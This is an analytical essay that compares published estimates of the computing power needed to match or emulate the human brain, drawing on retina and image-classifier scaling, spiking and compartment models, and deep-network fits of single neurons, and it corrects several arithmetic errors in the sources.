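Drexler concluded that a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity. He asked readers to consider what the opposite conclusion would require, rather than to accept his percentages. If matching the brain took more than 10^15 FLOP/s, transcribing speech would have to account for less than a millionth of the brain's activity, about as much as 86,000 average neurons contribute, and sorting images for less than a hundred-thousandth. Drexler found such small shares implausible across so many different tasks.

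This is a good argument if the programs and the brain are doing the same work. Drexler acknowledged that no part of the brain performs exactly the same task as a machine, and that the overlap shrinks as the task shifts from picking out shapes to understanding what they mean. Deep Speech 2, for example, turned sound into text without following the conversation. Drexler also could only use tasks that machines had already mastered, which are likely to be the ones that need relatively little computing. His comparisons would not show whether planning a research project takes far more computing per neuron than transcribing speech.

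### Byrnes's upper bound and Yudkowsky's old computers

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, arrives at 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s in *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*. He starts from Carlsmith's count of spikes through synapses, but thinks 10^14 synapses and one spike every ten seconds are better guesses than the higher values Carlsmith considers. He allows one FLOP for each spike through a synapse.

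Then he divides by something like 100, because simulating a machine part by part takes much more computation than doing the machine's task directly. For example, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. This would lower his estimate to between 10^11 and 10^12. He expects the requirement to fall further because the brain uses some of its capacity for things like smell and did not evolve to do science, so he calls 10^14 "very conservative".

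Byrnes says he offers no justification for the factor of 100. In December 2025 he added an example that happens to suggest a similar number. A programmer who wanted a perfect software copy of the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, struggled to run it at full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer. Imperfect copies that played the same games had run well on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s. The two clock speeds differ by a factor of about 120. Carlsmith notes that counting transistors can mislead even more, since assuming one FLOP per transistor per clock tick would overstate what a V100 graphics chip can do by a factor of 200,000.

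These examples show that copying a system's parts can waste a lot of computing power, but we can't infer from them how much it would waste for brains. The programmers who wrote the copies of the console that need little computing power knew which of its details the games depended on. Nobody knows this about the brain, and Byrnes lists this kind of ignorance as the most likely way for him to be badly wrong. Researchers might miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and compensate with brute-force computation.

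The RTX 4090, a high-end gaming graphics card from 2022, performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Byrnes gave a 75 percent chance that one gaming computer with this card could run, at human speed, an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. He was describing mature software, three years after the method for building such an AI becomes widely known. The first such systems might need far more computing power.

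One reader replied that graphics cards are badly suited to this kind of work. They reach their advertised speed only when multiplying large, dense blocks of numbers, while the brain's activity is sparse, with most possible connections absent and most neurons silent at any moment. The reader argued that running a brain-like network on such a card would require filling in the missing connections with zeros and updating everything about 100 times a second. That means 10^15 connections and 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's bound. Fetching the connection strengths from memory would also be a bottleneck, requiring about 100 cards even without the zeros.

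Byrnes answered that a programmer does not have to keep the brain's layout. He had estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of useful information, which the card could read through 100 times a second. He later raised the estimate to 100 gigabytes, after another reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. That much would not fit in the card's memory, though Byrnes says the change makes little difference to his conclusion.

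The reader's objection seems right that a present-day graphics card rated at 10^14 FLOP/s is not enough to run a program that copies the brain's wiring. Byrnes can avoid the objection by supposing a program organised quite differently, but then the spike count is little use for estimating how much computing power the program needs, and his estimate depends mostly on how much better he expects programmers to do than evolution.

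The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky goes much further in a conversation that Byrnes quotes. He thinks a superintelligence could probably run human-level intelligence at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also wouldn't be surprised if human programmers could do it on a home computer from 1995, perhaps after a hundred or a thousand years of work.

Byrnes knows of no written argument for either claim. He objects to the first because a few operations on every pixel of a live video feed would exceed the chip's speed, and because its 16 megabytes of memory seem too little to hold what a person knows about the world. Both claims are about the minimum for any possible design, and the brain is only indirect evidence of that minimum.

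### A closer look at the retina

Moravec's estimate covers two of the retina's functions, and neuroscientists have since described many more. The retina also anticipates where a moving object is going, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adjusts to enormous changes in brightness, and helps suppress vision while the eye jumps between points.

One way to include everything the retina does is to train a neural network to predict its output spike by spike. Carlsmith examined two such networks. Maheswaranathan and colleagues built one in 2019 for salamander retinas. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the recorded responses, close to the limit of about 0.8 set by variation in the retina's own responses. Batty and colleagues built the other in 2017 for primate retinas, and it captured about 80 percent of the variation that a model could explain. Carlsmith estimates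 that the first network needs about 10^7 FLOP/s for each output cell and the second about 10^8, compared with the 1,000 that Moravec had allowed.

With a million output cells, the retina alone would then take 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, as much as Moravec's estimate for the entire brain. Scaling up from the retina to the brain increases the disagreement, because how many times larger the brain is depends on how size is measured.

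| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec's sum | From the salamander network | From the primate network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |

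Moravec preferred to compare the retina and the brain by mass and volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Sandberg objected that the two tissues are built too differently for volume to be a very informative measure, and preferred to count neurons. The size of the retina is also uncertain. One source that Carlsmith cites puts it at about 0.4 cubic centimetres, which would make the brain only about 4,000 times as large.

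It isn't clear whether scaling up from the retina gives too low or too high an estimate for the whole brain. The retina probably learns less than the rest of the brain and has fewer feedback connections, so a typical piece of cortex might do more computing than a piece of retina the same size. Moravec thought the reverse, because vision matters so much to survival that evolution had probably refined the retina more than the average neural circuit.

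Carlsmith treats the high figures from these networks as weak evidence. Their designers did not try to find the smallest network that would work, and the FLOP/s per cell depend heavily on how many cells share one network. He assumed 2,500 cells for the salamander network, but with the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment, the figure per cell would be about 200 times higher. He also notes that the salamander network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict the response to a black-and-white image of 50 by 50 pixels. An image classifier can process a much larger colour picture ten times a second, finding the edges and naming the object, with about half as many FLOP/s, so predicting every spike may be harder than seeing.

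### From image classifiers to the whole brain

Carlsmith also applied the method to the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. He used EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to process ten images a second, the same computing power as the classifier Drexler used. He then added a correction for what the classifier lacks. People recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of object, take in more visual detail, and cope better with unfamiliar angles and settings.

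| | Share of the visual cortex doing the classifier's job | Extra computing needed to match people | Whole-brain FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 1% | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 0.3% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith says he largely made these inputs up. The share of the visual cortex that names objects is the more troubling one, because it may have no true value. He compares the problem to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" No part of the visual cortex is devoted only to naming objects, and in mice it also responds to running and to where the animal thinks it is in a maze.

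The estimates also depend on the choice of task. A program that locates several objects in a picture, which people also do without effort, can require 300 times as much computation per image as EfficientNet-B2. Using that program instead could raise every estimate in the table by more than two orders of magnitude.

### Why the answers differ so much

All these estimates have the same form:

whole-brain FLOP/s = program's cost × correction for what it can't do ÷ share of the brain that does the job

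For the retina, the program needs between 10^9 and 10^14 FLOP/s, depending on whether it has to find edges or reproduce spikes. The scaling factor ranges from 10^3 to 10^6, so multiplying the two gives estimates from 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s. With image classifiers, the program's computing requirement hardly varies. Drexler and Carlsmith both start from 10^10 FLOP/s, but Drexler gets 10^13 while Carlsmith gets anything up to 3 × 10^17. The difference comes entirely from their guesses for the share and the correction.

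The functional method can't show that less than 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, because the low estimates assume that a program which finds edges or transcribes speech does most of what the matching piece of brain does, and that is the point in dispute. The method is more useful for showing what someone must assume to defend a high estimate. Carlsmith works out that to get well above 10^17 FLOP/s from an image classifier, one would have to say that the classifier needs a thousand times more computing to match even 1 percent of the first visual area of the cortex. He takes this as weak evidence that his own range of 10^13 to 10^17 is not far too low. To reach 10^21, one would have to multiply the classifier's computing by thousands more, or match it to a far smaller share of the cortex.

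## The case for 10^18 FLOP/s as the ceiling

Unlike estimates scaled up from the retina or an image classifier, the argument for a ceiling of 10^18 FLOP/s starts from a theory of how a neuron works. That theory, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, is about the simplest in use. A neuron adds up its inputs, the total leaks away over some tens of milliseconds, and the neuron fires if the total crosses a threshold before then. If this model captures everything about neurons that matters to behaviour, then a computer that does these sums for every neuron and synapse, with the right wiring, can do whatever the brain does. The ceiling comes from a generous count of the operations this would take.

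As with Tegmark's numbers, updating 10^15 synapses every millisecond, at one operation per update, takes 10^18 FLOP/s. A spike lasts about a millisecond, so updating this often loses little information about its timing.

Most of that computation is spare. If the average neuron fires once a second, a typical synapse receives one spike for every 1,000 times the computer updates it. The ceiling therefore allows 1,000 operations for each spike through a synapse, while the simplest model needs one. With 10^14 synapses, it allows 10,000. The spare operations could model synapses that weaken with repeated use, weights that change with learning, or a more complicated neuron. So 10^18 FLOP/s could still be enough even if the integrate-and-fire theory is somewhat wrong. Anyone who thinks it is too low has to argue that each spike through a synapse requires more than 1,000 useful operations, or that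 neurons fire much more often than most estimates suggest.

### What a fixed clock adds to the bill

The slack comes from updating synapses on a fixed clock. A clocked program does the same amount of work however active the brain is, while an event-driven program computes only when a spike arrives. The ratio of their workloads is roughly the number of updates per second divided by the number of spikes per second, or 1,000 for a millisecond clock and neurons that fire once a second. Many simulators use a finer clock, and the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* by Zanichelli and colleagues puts the typical interval at 0.1 milliseconds, which raises the ratio to 10,000. At that interval, 10^15 synapses would need 10^19 FLOP/s even at one operation per update.

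There are still reasons to use a clock. A spike's effect on the receiving neuron rises and fades over several milliseconds, so a program that follows this curve separately at each synapse has something to compute at every tick. Clocked updates are also regular, which suits chips that apply one operation to a long block of numbers, whereas processing spikes as they arrive requires access to scattered places in memory. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that waiting for spikes would reduce the computation needed to emulate a whole brain by a few orders of magnitude, but they warn that the saving shrinks in dense, busy networks, where keeping track of the spikes becomes a large task.

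A program can also use a clock for the neurons and wait for spikes at the synapses. In the integrate-and-fire model the inputs simply add, so the program can pool them into a running total for each neuron and let that total fade. Using ten operations per update and a clock that ticks every 0.1 milliseconds, the cost is roughly

10^11 neurons × 10^4 updates per second × 10 = 10^16 FLOP/s

plus

10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 10 = 10^16 FLOP/s.

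The total is 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Putting the synapses on the same clock would raise it to 10^20. Both programs represent the same neurons and synapses and rest on the same theory of the brain, so the theory doesn't imply 10^18, or any other figure, until someone also decides how to write the program.

### The two rows behind the range

The 10^15 in Sandberg and Bostrom's table comes from level 3, which divides the brain into 10^8 populations of about a thousand neurons each. The figure therefore depends on averaging over individual neurons. Moravec similarly hoped that efficient programs could imitate what a thousand neurons do together, but here the assumption is about which details an emulation could leave out.

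Level 4 adds back the individual neurons. The factors in its row (10^15 connections, 10 FLOP each, 1,000 steps a second) multiply to 10^19 FLOP/s, ten times the 10^18 printed there.

The row would come to 10^18 if each connection took one operation, or if there were 10^14 connections. Applying the 10 FLOP to neurons instead of connections gives only 10^15. Rounding doesn't explain the difference either, since the figures for level 3 and levels 6 to 10 all multiply exactly.

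The dates in the same table show that Sandberg and Bostrom used 10^18 FLOP/s for level 4, not 10^19. They assumed that the computing power a dollar buys in ordinary computers grows tenfold every 6.4 years. At that rate, a million dollars would buy enough for level 3 in 2023 and for level 4 in 2042. That 19-year gap matches a thousandfold increase, from 10^15 to 10^18. With 10^19, the level 4 date would have been about 2048. On their faster trend for supercomputers, the level 4 date would have moved from 2019 to about 2023.

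This hardly mattered for Sandberg and Bostrom's purpose. They described the inputs as "quite debatable" and noted that an extra factor of ten would delay emulation by only about five years. It matters more if 10^18 is treated as a limit, because the row, taken literally, puts a spiking model at 10^19 FLOP/s, ten times the supposed ceiling. Replacing the 10^15 connections with 10^14, which is closer to recent counts, would lower the figure to 10^18, but a time step of 0.1 milliseconds would raise it back to 10^19. Sandberg and Bostrom never offered 10^18 as a maximum, and it is best read as a central estimate for one kind of program, uncertain by at least a factor of ten either way.

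### Estimates that fall between the two figures

Several older estimates fall between 10^15 and 10^18. Sandberg and Bostrom list a 1999 estimate by Kurzweil, who multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections and 200 calculations a second to get 2 × 10^16. Bostrom's own 1998 estimate assumes 5,000 synapses per neuron and 100 signals a second, each worth five bits, for a total of about 10^17 operations a second. An entry credited to Dix in 2005 assumes fewer neurons with more synapses and gets 10^16. The entry credited to Malickas spans the whole range.

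These estimates all use a rate of at least 100 events per second at every synapse. Those rates are far higher than the average neuron's firing rate and, except at Malickas's upper limit, lower than the 1,000 ticks per second of a millisecond clock. The table recalculates each estimate with the same number of synapses but different rates, counting one operation per event.

| Estimate | Synapses | Events per second at each | Result as listed | At 1 spike per second | At 1,000 updates per second |
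|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malickas, 1996 | 10^13 to 10^15 | 100 to 1,000 | 10^15 to 10^18 | 10^13 to 10^15 | 10^16 to 10^18 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 10^17 | 5 × 10^14 | 5 × 10^17 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 2 × 10^16 | 10^14 | 10^17 |
| Dix, 2005 | 10^14 | 100 | 10^16 | 10^14 | 10^17 |

All four estimates fall to 10^15 FLOP/s or below with realistic firing rates, and rise towards 10^18 if they count operations at every tick of a clock. The middle of the range is therefore weak independent evidence, because it mostly reflects a habit of overestimating how often neurons fire.

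### Converting from communication speed

AI Impacts' estimate in traversed edges per second (TEPS) is based on communication instead of arithmetic. Grace (2015) explains in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* that moving information can slow a large computer more than arithmetic does, and that the brain, which spends a lot of its resources on communication, may have the same problem. If so, the most informative comparison is how fast each can move information.

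The TEPS benchmark requires a machine to build a large network of points and links and then search it. A brain can't run this test, so Grace instead estimated how often spikes cross synapses, multiplying 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second to get 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The best machine at the time, the supercomputer Sequoia, scored 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, so she put the brain at between one and thirty times its power.

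So far this is the familiar count of spikes through synapses under another name. Converting it to FLOP/s raises it into the popular range. Among the eight supercomputers that AI Impacts compared, the median machine followed 1.9 billion links per second for every 10^12 FLOP/s. (The accompanying text quotes the mean, 1.7, but the calculation uses the median, which changes the answer by only about a tenth.) Dividing the count by this ratio gives 0.9 to 33.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

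The same ratio means that a supercomputer has about 530 FLOP for each link it follows. Applying it to the brain assumes 530 operations for each spike through a synapse, but the calculation doesn't show that a synapse does anywhere near that much. At one operation per spike, the estimate would be 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, entirely below the popular range.

The ratio also changes over time. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, every two years peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while the speed of the links between chips has grown by a factor of only 1.4. If TEPS scores grow at the same rate as link speed, a conversion based on machines built ten years later would give the brain about 45 times as many FLOP/s. The estimate is useful for forecasting when computers would match the brain at communication, which was Grace's purpose, but its FLOP/s figure reflects how engineers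 balance supercomputers more than how much computing the brain does.

### Two counts from 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues made a new count using a method Skocik and Long published in 2014. The method adds up the arithmetic operations in one update of a neuron model and a synapse model, then multiplies by the number of neurons, synapses and updates. They applied it to two models of the brain. The simpler one uses integrate-and-fire neurons, with synapses whose effect rises and fades along a fixed curve. The other divides each neuron into five electrical compartments and includes synapses that weaken or strengthen over short periods.

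With a clocked program using 16-bit numbers, one modern graphics chip (GPU) could simulate a worm's or a fly's brain. A mouse brain would probably need a fairly small cluster of GPUs. A human brain would need a very large cluster, though xAI's Colossus, which then had 100,000 chips and a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP/s, would be enough. The requirement for a human brain could therefore be well above 10^18 FLOP/s, as one would expect when the program updates every 0.1 milliseconds. When Zanichelli and colleagues instead updated synapses only in response to spikes, the computing power needed fell by several orders of magnitude for every species, even in the more complex version.

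They caution that neither version sets an upper bound. Both omit the slower chemical signals that adjust how neurons respond. Both also omit lasting changes in the synapses, so an emulation built this way could not form new memories.

Memory looks like the harder constraint. A mouse brain in the five-compartment version would again need a small cluster just to hold its changing values, and a human brain would need one close in size to Colossus. El Capitan, a supercomputer that runs at more than 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, exceeds the popular ceiling, but its 5.4 petabytes of fast memory fall short of the 8 petabytes that Sandberg and Bostrom's older roadmap allowed for a spiking model. It is about 42,400 times as fast as a leading machine from 2004 but has only 540 times the memory.

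The other count comes from Ma and Guo, whose *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* contains two estimates. The lower one, which assumes that every neuron fires as fast as it can, tops out at 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The higher one, 6.24 × 10^18, begins with how much the brain could store. Ma and Guo suppose that groups of neurons hold information in repeating patterns of activity, and they estimate a total capacity of about 7.5 × 10^18 bytes. They assume that the brain can work through all of it every 50 milliseconds, and that one operation uses three 64-bit numbers, two going in and one coming out:

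(7.5 × 10^18 × 8 bits) ÷ (3 × 64 bits × 0.05 seconds) ≈ 6.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s

The result depends on the storage figure, which is hard to believe. Ma and Guo get that figure by assuming that neurons can distinguish moments separated by the Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds, which they call the physical limit. They also give a conservative capacity of 8.24 × 10^15 bytes. With that figure, the same formula gives about 7 × 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly 900 times lower than their main result.

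Ma and Guo check their estimate of 6.24 × 10^18 operations a second against the brain's energy use. At the minimum energy that Landauer's principle sets for erasing one bit of information, that many operations would take 2.37 watts. The brain spends about 3 watts on computing and communication, so they conclude that it works at 79 percent of the physical limit and that their estimate is reasonable. But any lower estimate would also fit within 3 watts, so the check doesn't support theirs over one a thousand times smaller. It can rule out estimates that are too high, given their assumptions about the size of each operation.

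### Spiking models the size of a human brain

Since 2022, researchers have been able to test some of this arithmetic on models with as many neurons as a human brain. The first in the table is the Digital Brain, from *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024). The others are from *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) and *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026).

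| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Slowdown against real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, human brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 times |
| Golosio and colleagues, visual areas of a macaque | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | 32 GPUs | about 15 times |
| Feng and colleagues, human brain | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen | none given |

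Progress has been fast. Izhikevich's 2005 simulation had about twenty times as many synapses as the Digital Brain but ran more than four million times slower than real time.

The Digital Brain also shows how clock steps and spikes both add to computing time in practice. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), one second of activity took 65 seconds to compute when neurons fired about 7 times a second, 78.8 seconds at 15, and 118.8 seconds at 30. Computing time less than doubled while the firing rate rose more than fourfold. A straight line through the first and last results suggests that about 49 of the 65 seconds go to work the machine does even when no neurons fire.

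None of these runs directly measures how many FLOP/s a brain model needs. The 18,432 LineShine nodes have a combined peak of about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, twice the popular ceiling, but CerebroSim sustained 2.4 × 10^16, about 1 percent of that peak. The sustained figure would have to be multiplied by the simulation's slowdown to give the speed needed to keep up with a living brain.

Much of the gap between peak and actual speed comes from moving data. Feng and colleagues found that the average message between processes held only 357 bytes, which would use about 4 percent of a network link's capacity. Delivering a spike inside a node requires fetching data from scattered places in memory and doing very little arithmetic with it. Running the roadmap's level 4 exactly as written would require reading 8,000 terabytes a thousand times a second. That is 8 million terabytes a second, about 54 times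 what the fast memory in all those nodes can deliver.

The macaque model shows how far this can inflate an estimate based on hardware. Each of its 32 chips has a theoretical peak of about 10^14 FLOP/s. If we multiply their combined peak by 15 to reach real time, and then by about 4,000 to reach 10^14 synapses, a human brain would seem to need 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Yet the mixed program described earlier needs only about 2 × 10^16 operations a second, with ten times as many synapses. Golosio and colleagues say the main bottleneck in large simulations of this kind is sending spikes between the nodes of a cluster. Projecting from smaller runs, they expect their method to reach 2 × 10^10 neurons and 10^14 synapses on JUPITER, a new European supercomputer.

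So the largest machines can now run a spiking model of human size, which supports treating 10^18 as roughly the right scale for the hardware. These runs couldn't have shown whether such a model would think. Feng and colleagues used brain scans to decide how many neurons to put in each of about 20,000 small regions and how strongly to connect the regions. Within those limits, the program drew the individual connections and their strengths at random. Random background activity stood in for other inputs. The published results compare firing patterns under normal and epileptic conditions, using 5,638 neurons from an area of cortex that handles touch.

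The model also could not learn. To save memory, CerebroSim can discard its synapses and regenerate each one from a random seed when it is needed to transmit a spike, much as Izhikevich's program did. In a test on a small part of the brain, this cut memory use to about a fifth. It works only if the synapses never change, because the seed can't reproduce a strength that experience has altered. Feng and colleagues left learning out because they thought there was too little biological evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain. Golosio and colleagues point out that the Digital Brain does not store information about individual synapses, which saves memory in a similar way.

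The lack of intelligent behaviour in networks like these doesn't count against the 10^18 figure, because a computer with every connection in the wrong place would fail at any speed. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute helped to simulate a mouse cortex in finer detail in 2025, running about 32 times slower than real time. He told GeekWire that a successful run "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate." He thought that monkey-scale brain simulations were now technically feasible, but that making them realistic would take much more experimental data.

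## The case that 10^18 FLOP/s is too low

The spiking models behind the 10^18 figure treat each neuron as a single point where inputs add up. A real neuron has branches, and the voltage differs from one part of it to another. Its dendrites contain channels that open and close with the local voltage, so a few inputs arriving close together can set off a surge much larger than the sum of their separate effects. Sandberg and Bostrom call this "dendritic computing" and think it possible that no point model can reproduce it. If none can, 10^18 FLOP/s is probably too low even for an emulation that leaves out chemistry.

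### What a compartment model computes

A compartment model cuts a neuron into segments short enough that the voltage within each is nearly uniform. Each segment then behaves like a small electrical circuit. The membrane stores charge, and the ion channels let current through at a rate that changes with the voltage. At every time step the computer solves an equation of this form for each segment:

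C × (change in V per second) = current from neighbouring segments + current from synapses − Σ g × (V − E)

V is the segment's voltage and C is its capacity to store charge. The sum is over the types of ion channel. For each type, g measures how easily current passes through it at that moment, and E is the voltage at which that current stops. The computer must also update each g, because channels take time to open and close. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published the classic version in 1952. Calculating a single spike then took eight hours on a hand-cranked calculator.

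Modellers usually choose segments so short that the voltage changes by only about 5 percent from one to the next. In heavily branched neurons, that can mean 10 micrometres or less. Sandberg and Bostrom allow roughly one segment per synapse, or 10^15 for the brain. They also allow 10^4 time steps per second, because ion channels can open in a tenth of a millisecond. At 1,000 operations per segment per step, that gives the 10^22 FLOP/s of level 5. This estimate doesn't include biochemistry, so the usual exception for biochemistry doesn't apply to it.

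### Two prices for the same model

The 10^22 estimate is probably ten times too high. Sandberg and Bostrom give the 1,000 operations as a figure per millisecond, but they multiply it by the number of tenths of a millisecond in a second. The 1.2 × 10^18 in their appendix is too low because it leaves out a factor of 1,000.

Their own list of neuron models confirms this. It puts the Hodgkin-Huxley model at 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond, a figure taken from a 2004 paper by Izhikevich. Carlsmith, using the same paper, reports about 120 operations per tenth of a millisecond, or roughly 10^6 per second.

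The roadmap gives about 10^18 FLOP/s in one place and 10^22 in another for much the same model. The corrected figure of 1.2 × 10^21 is better. The appendix entry also has a memory error. At 14 bytes per segment, the whole brain would need 1.12 × 10^17 bits, but the printed figure is 1.12 × 10^28.

Most of the computation comes from dividing the dendrites into segments. A Hodgkin-Huxley model with a single segment for each of 10^11 neurons would need only 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so modeling ion channels doesn't by itself exceed the popular upper limit of 10^18 FLOP/s. That limit would allow about eight segments per neuron, and a model with thousands would exceed it.

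Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 2006 review by Herz and colleagues, which found that neuron models with few compartments can perform most of the task-specific computations known to matter biologically. The possible exception was some forms of nonlinear processing in dendrites. The argument from electrical activity that 10^18 FLOP/s is too low depends largely on how important that exception is.

### Adding the chemistry

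Level 6 tracks about 100 substances in each of 10^16 compartments, ten times as many compartments as level 5. If each update takes as much computation as at level 5, that requires 10^25 FLOP/s. Including proteins multiplies the total by ten, and so does including the different states of protein complexes. Tracking where those complexes are in the cell adds another factor of ten and requires time steps a hundred times shorter, which brings the total to 10^30 FLOP/s.

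There is good reason to think some of this chemistry matters. Neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust how neurons respond, can switch a network from one pattern of firing to another. About 200 chemical species help change the strength of synapses, and lasting changes also depend on which genes are active. But Sandberg and Bostrom note that much of this chemistry may be redundant ways of carrying out a few core functions. They think it very likely that a single weight per synapse is too simple, and that a handful of variables would cover most of what researchers have observed.

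The 10^25 figure also assumes 10,000 updates a second, though gene activity changes over minutes or hours. With one update a second, the same row would come to 10^21, about the same as the corrected electrical model. The popular claim conflates whether chemistry matters with whether modeling it takes 10^25 FLOP/s.

The philosopher Paul Thagard argued in 2002 that the brain has far more computing elements than neurons, possibly as many as its protein molecules, which he put at 10^17. Sandberg and Bostrom list his estimate as 10^23 FLOP/s, which is a million operations per second for each protein.

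Carlsmith's approach gives a reason to doubt this way of counting. Processes inside a cell can affect the brain's performance on tasks only if they change the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out the proteins. The signals may still be hard to reproduce, so researchers have tried to measure how large a model of one neuron has to be.

### A deep network for one neuron

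The best-known attempt is by Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*. They used a detailed compartment model of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex, a large cell with long dendrites. They fed the model random patterns of spikes and recorded its voltage and output. Then they trained artificial neural networks to predict that output from the same inputs, one millisecond at a time.

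They first tried the method on an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. A network with a single hidden unit was enough to predict the neuron's spikes, with an AUC of 0.997. AUC is the chance that the network gives a higher spike probability to a random millisecond with a spike than to a random millisecond without one. Guessing would score 0.5.

The pyramidal neuron was much harder to fit. An extensive search of ordinary fully connected networks, both deep and wide, found none that fitted well. A network designed for sequences, with seven layers of 128 channels each, did fit. It reached an AUC of 0.9911 and explained 94.6 percent of the variation in voltage at the cell body.

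Beniaguev and colleagues traced most of the difficulty to NMDA receptors, a type of channel found at many synapses. The current through these receptors depends on the voltage that neighbouring synapses have already produced, and it lasts for tens of milliseconds. The effect of an input therefore depends on recent activity nearby on the same branch.

*Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* gives the size of the seven-layer network as 9.2 million parameters. If a program uses each parameter once per millisecond, and we count each use as one operation, the cost for a brain of such neurons would be

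9.2 × 10^6 parameters × 10^3 updates per second × 10^11 neurons ≈ 9 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

Counting multiplications and additions separately would double this. The result is close to the corrected figure for a compartment model, but it isn't independent support, because the network was imitating a compartment model.

Four layers performed nearly as well as seven, so the headline figure of seven layers isn't a measurement of the neuron. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the brain research centre in Jerusalem where the study was done, describes the result as 600 to 900 artificial neurons for one real one. It leaves open how much of this capability the brain uses.

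Multiplying by 10^11 also treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell, but most of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which are tiny and have only a few inputs each.

### Much smaller networks for the same neuron

How large a network needs to be depends on how hard the problem is and how well the network's design suits it. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) fitted the same simulated neuron with a design closer to biology. Its model has around 20 memory units, each fading at its own rate. At every step, a small network with one hidden layer updates these units using their current contents and the new inputs. The seven-layer network had no running memory, so it had to work from a long window of past inputs.

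A second version uses the neuron's shape. It adds up the inputs along each of 45 branches and passes only the totals to the small network, cutting the number of parameters by a further factor of about seven.

The table gives the whole-brain cost of each model, counting one operation per parameter per millisecond for 10^11 neurons.

| Model of the same simulated neuron | Parameters | AUC | Implied FLOP/s for a brain |
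|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 1,280 | 0.912 | 1.3 × 10^17 |
| Leaky memory with branches, smallest version | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 5 × 10^17 |
| Leaky memory with branches, standard version | 8,104 | above 0.991 | 8 × 10^17 |
| Leaky memory without branches | 53,000 | about 0.991 | 5 × 10^18 |
| LSTM, an older general-purpose network for sequences | 266,000 | about 0.991 | 3 × 10^19 |
| Seven-layer network | 9.2 million | 0.9911 | 9 × 10^20 |

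The integrate-and-fire model ranks a pair of moments wrongly about ten times as often as the better models. Spieler and colleagues also found that removing the hidden layer from their model made it perform considerably worse. So this neuron does something that simple addition misses. But the smallest accurate model has only about four times as many parameters as the integrate-and-fire model, and it would fit under the 10^18 ceiling.

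The model could need even less computing power, because more than half of its parameters are weights on individual inputs, which a program needs only when a spike arrives. Updating only the other parameters every millisecond would take about 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

These results have several limitations. The 1,278 input channels are few for a large human neuron, which can have 10,000 synapses or more. The branch model works only when researchers specify which inputs are neighbours. It also copies a neuron that isn't learning, so simulating changes to the synapses would take extra computation. Spieler and colleagues point out that the model size needed depends on what counts as a good enough fit. A neuron is silent in most milliseconds, so even a model with a very high AUC can predict many spikes that never occur.

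Other work suggests that compartment models use more computation than their behaviour requires. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* describes a network that reproduced detailed pyramidal neurons and ran more than a thousand times faster than conventional software for 50 cells. It was projected to run 100,000 times faster for 5,000 cells. These figures compare running times rather than operation counts, so they can't be converted directly into a saving in FLOP/s.

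The estimate also depends on how accurately a model must predict a neuron's output. According to the review *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel showed in 2003 that a two-layer network could predict a pyramidal neuron's average firing rate. Beniaguev and colleagues needed a much larger network to predict output millisecond by millisecond. Carlsmith guesses that firing rates are enough in many parts of the brain, but not all.

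### Human neurons

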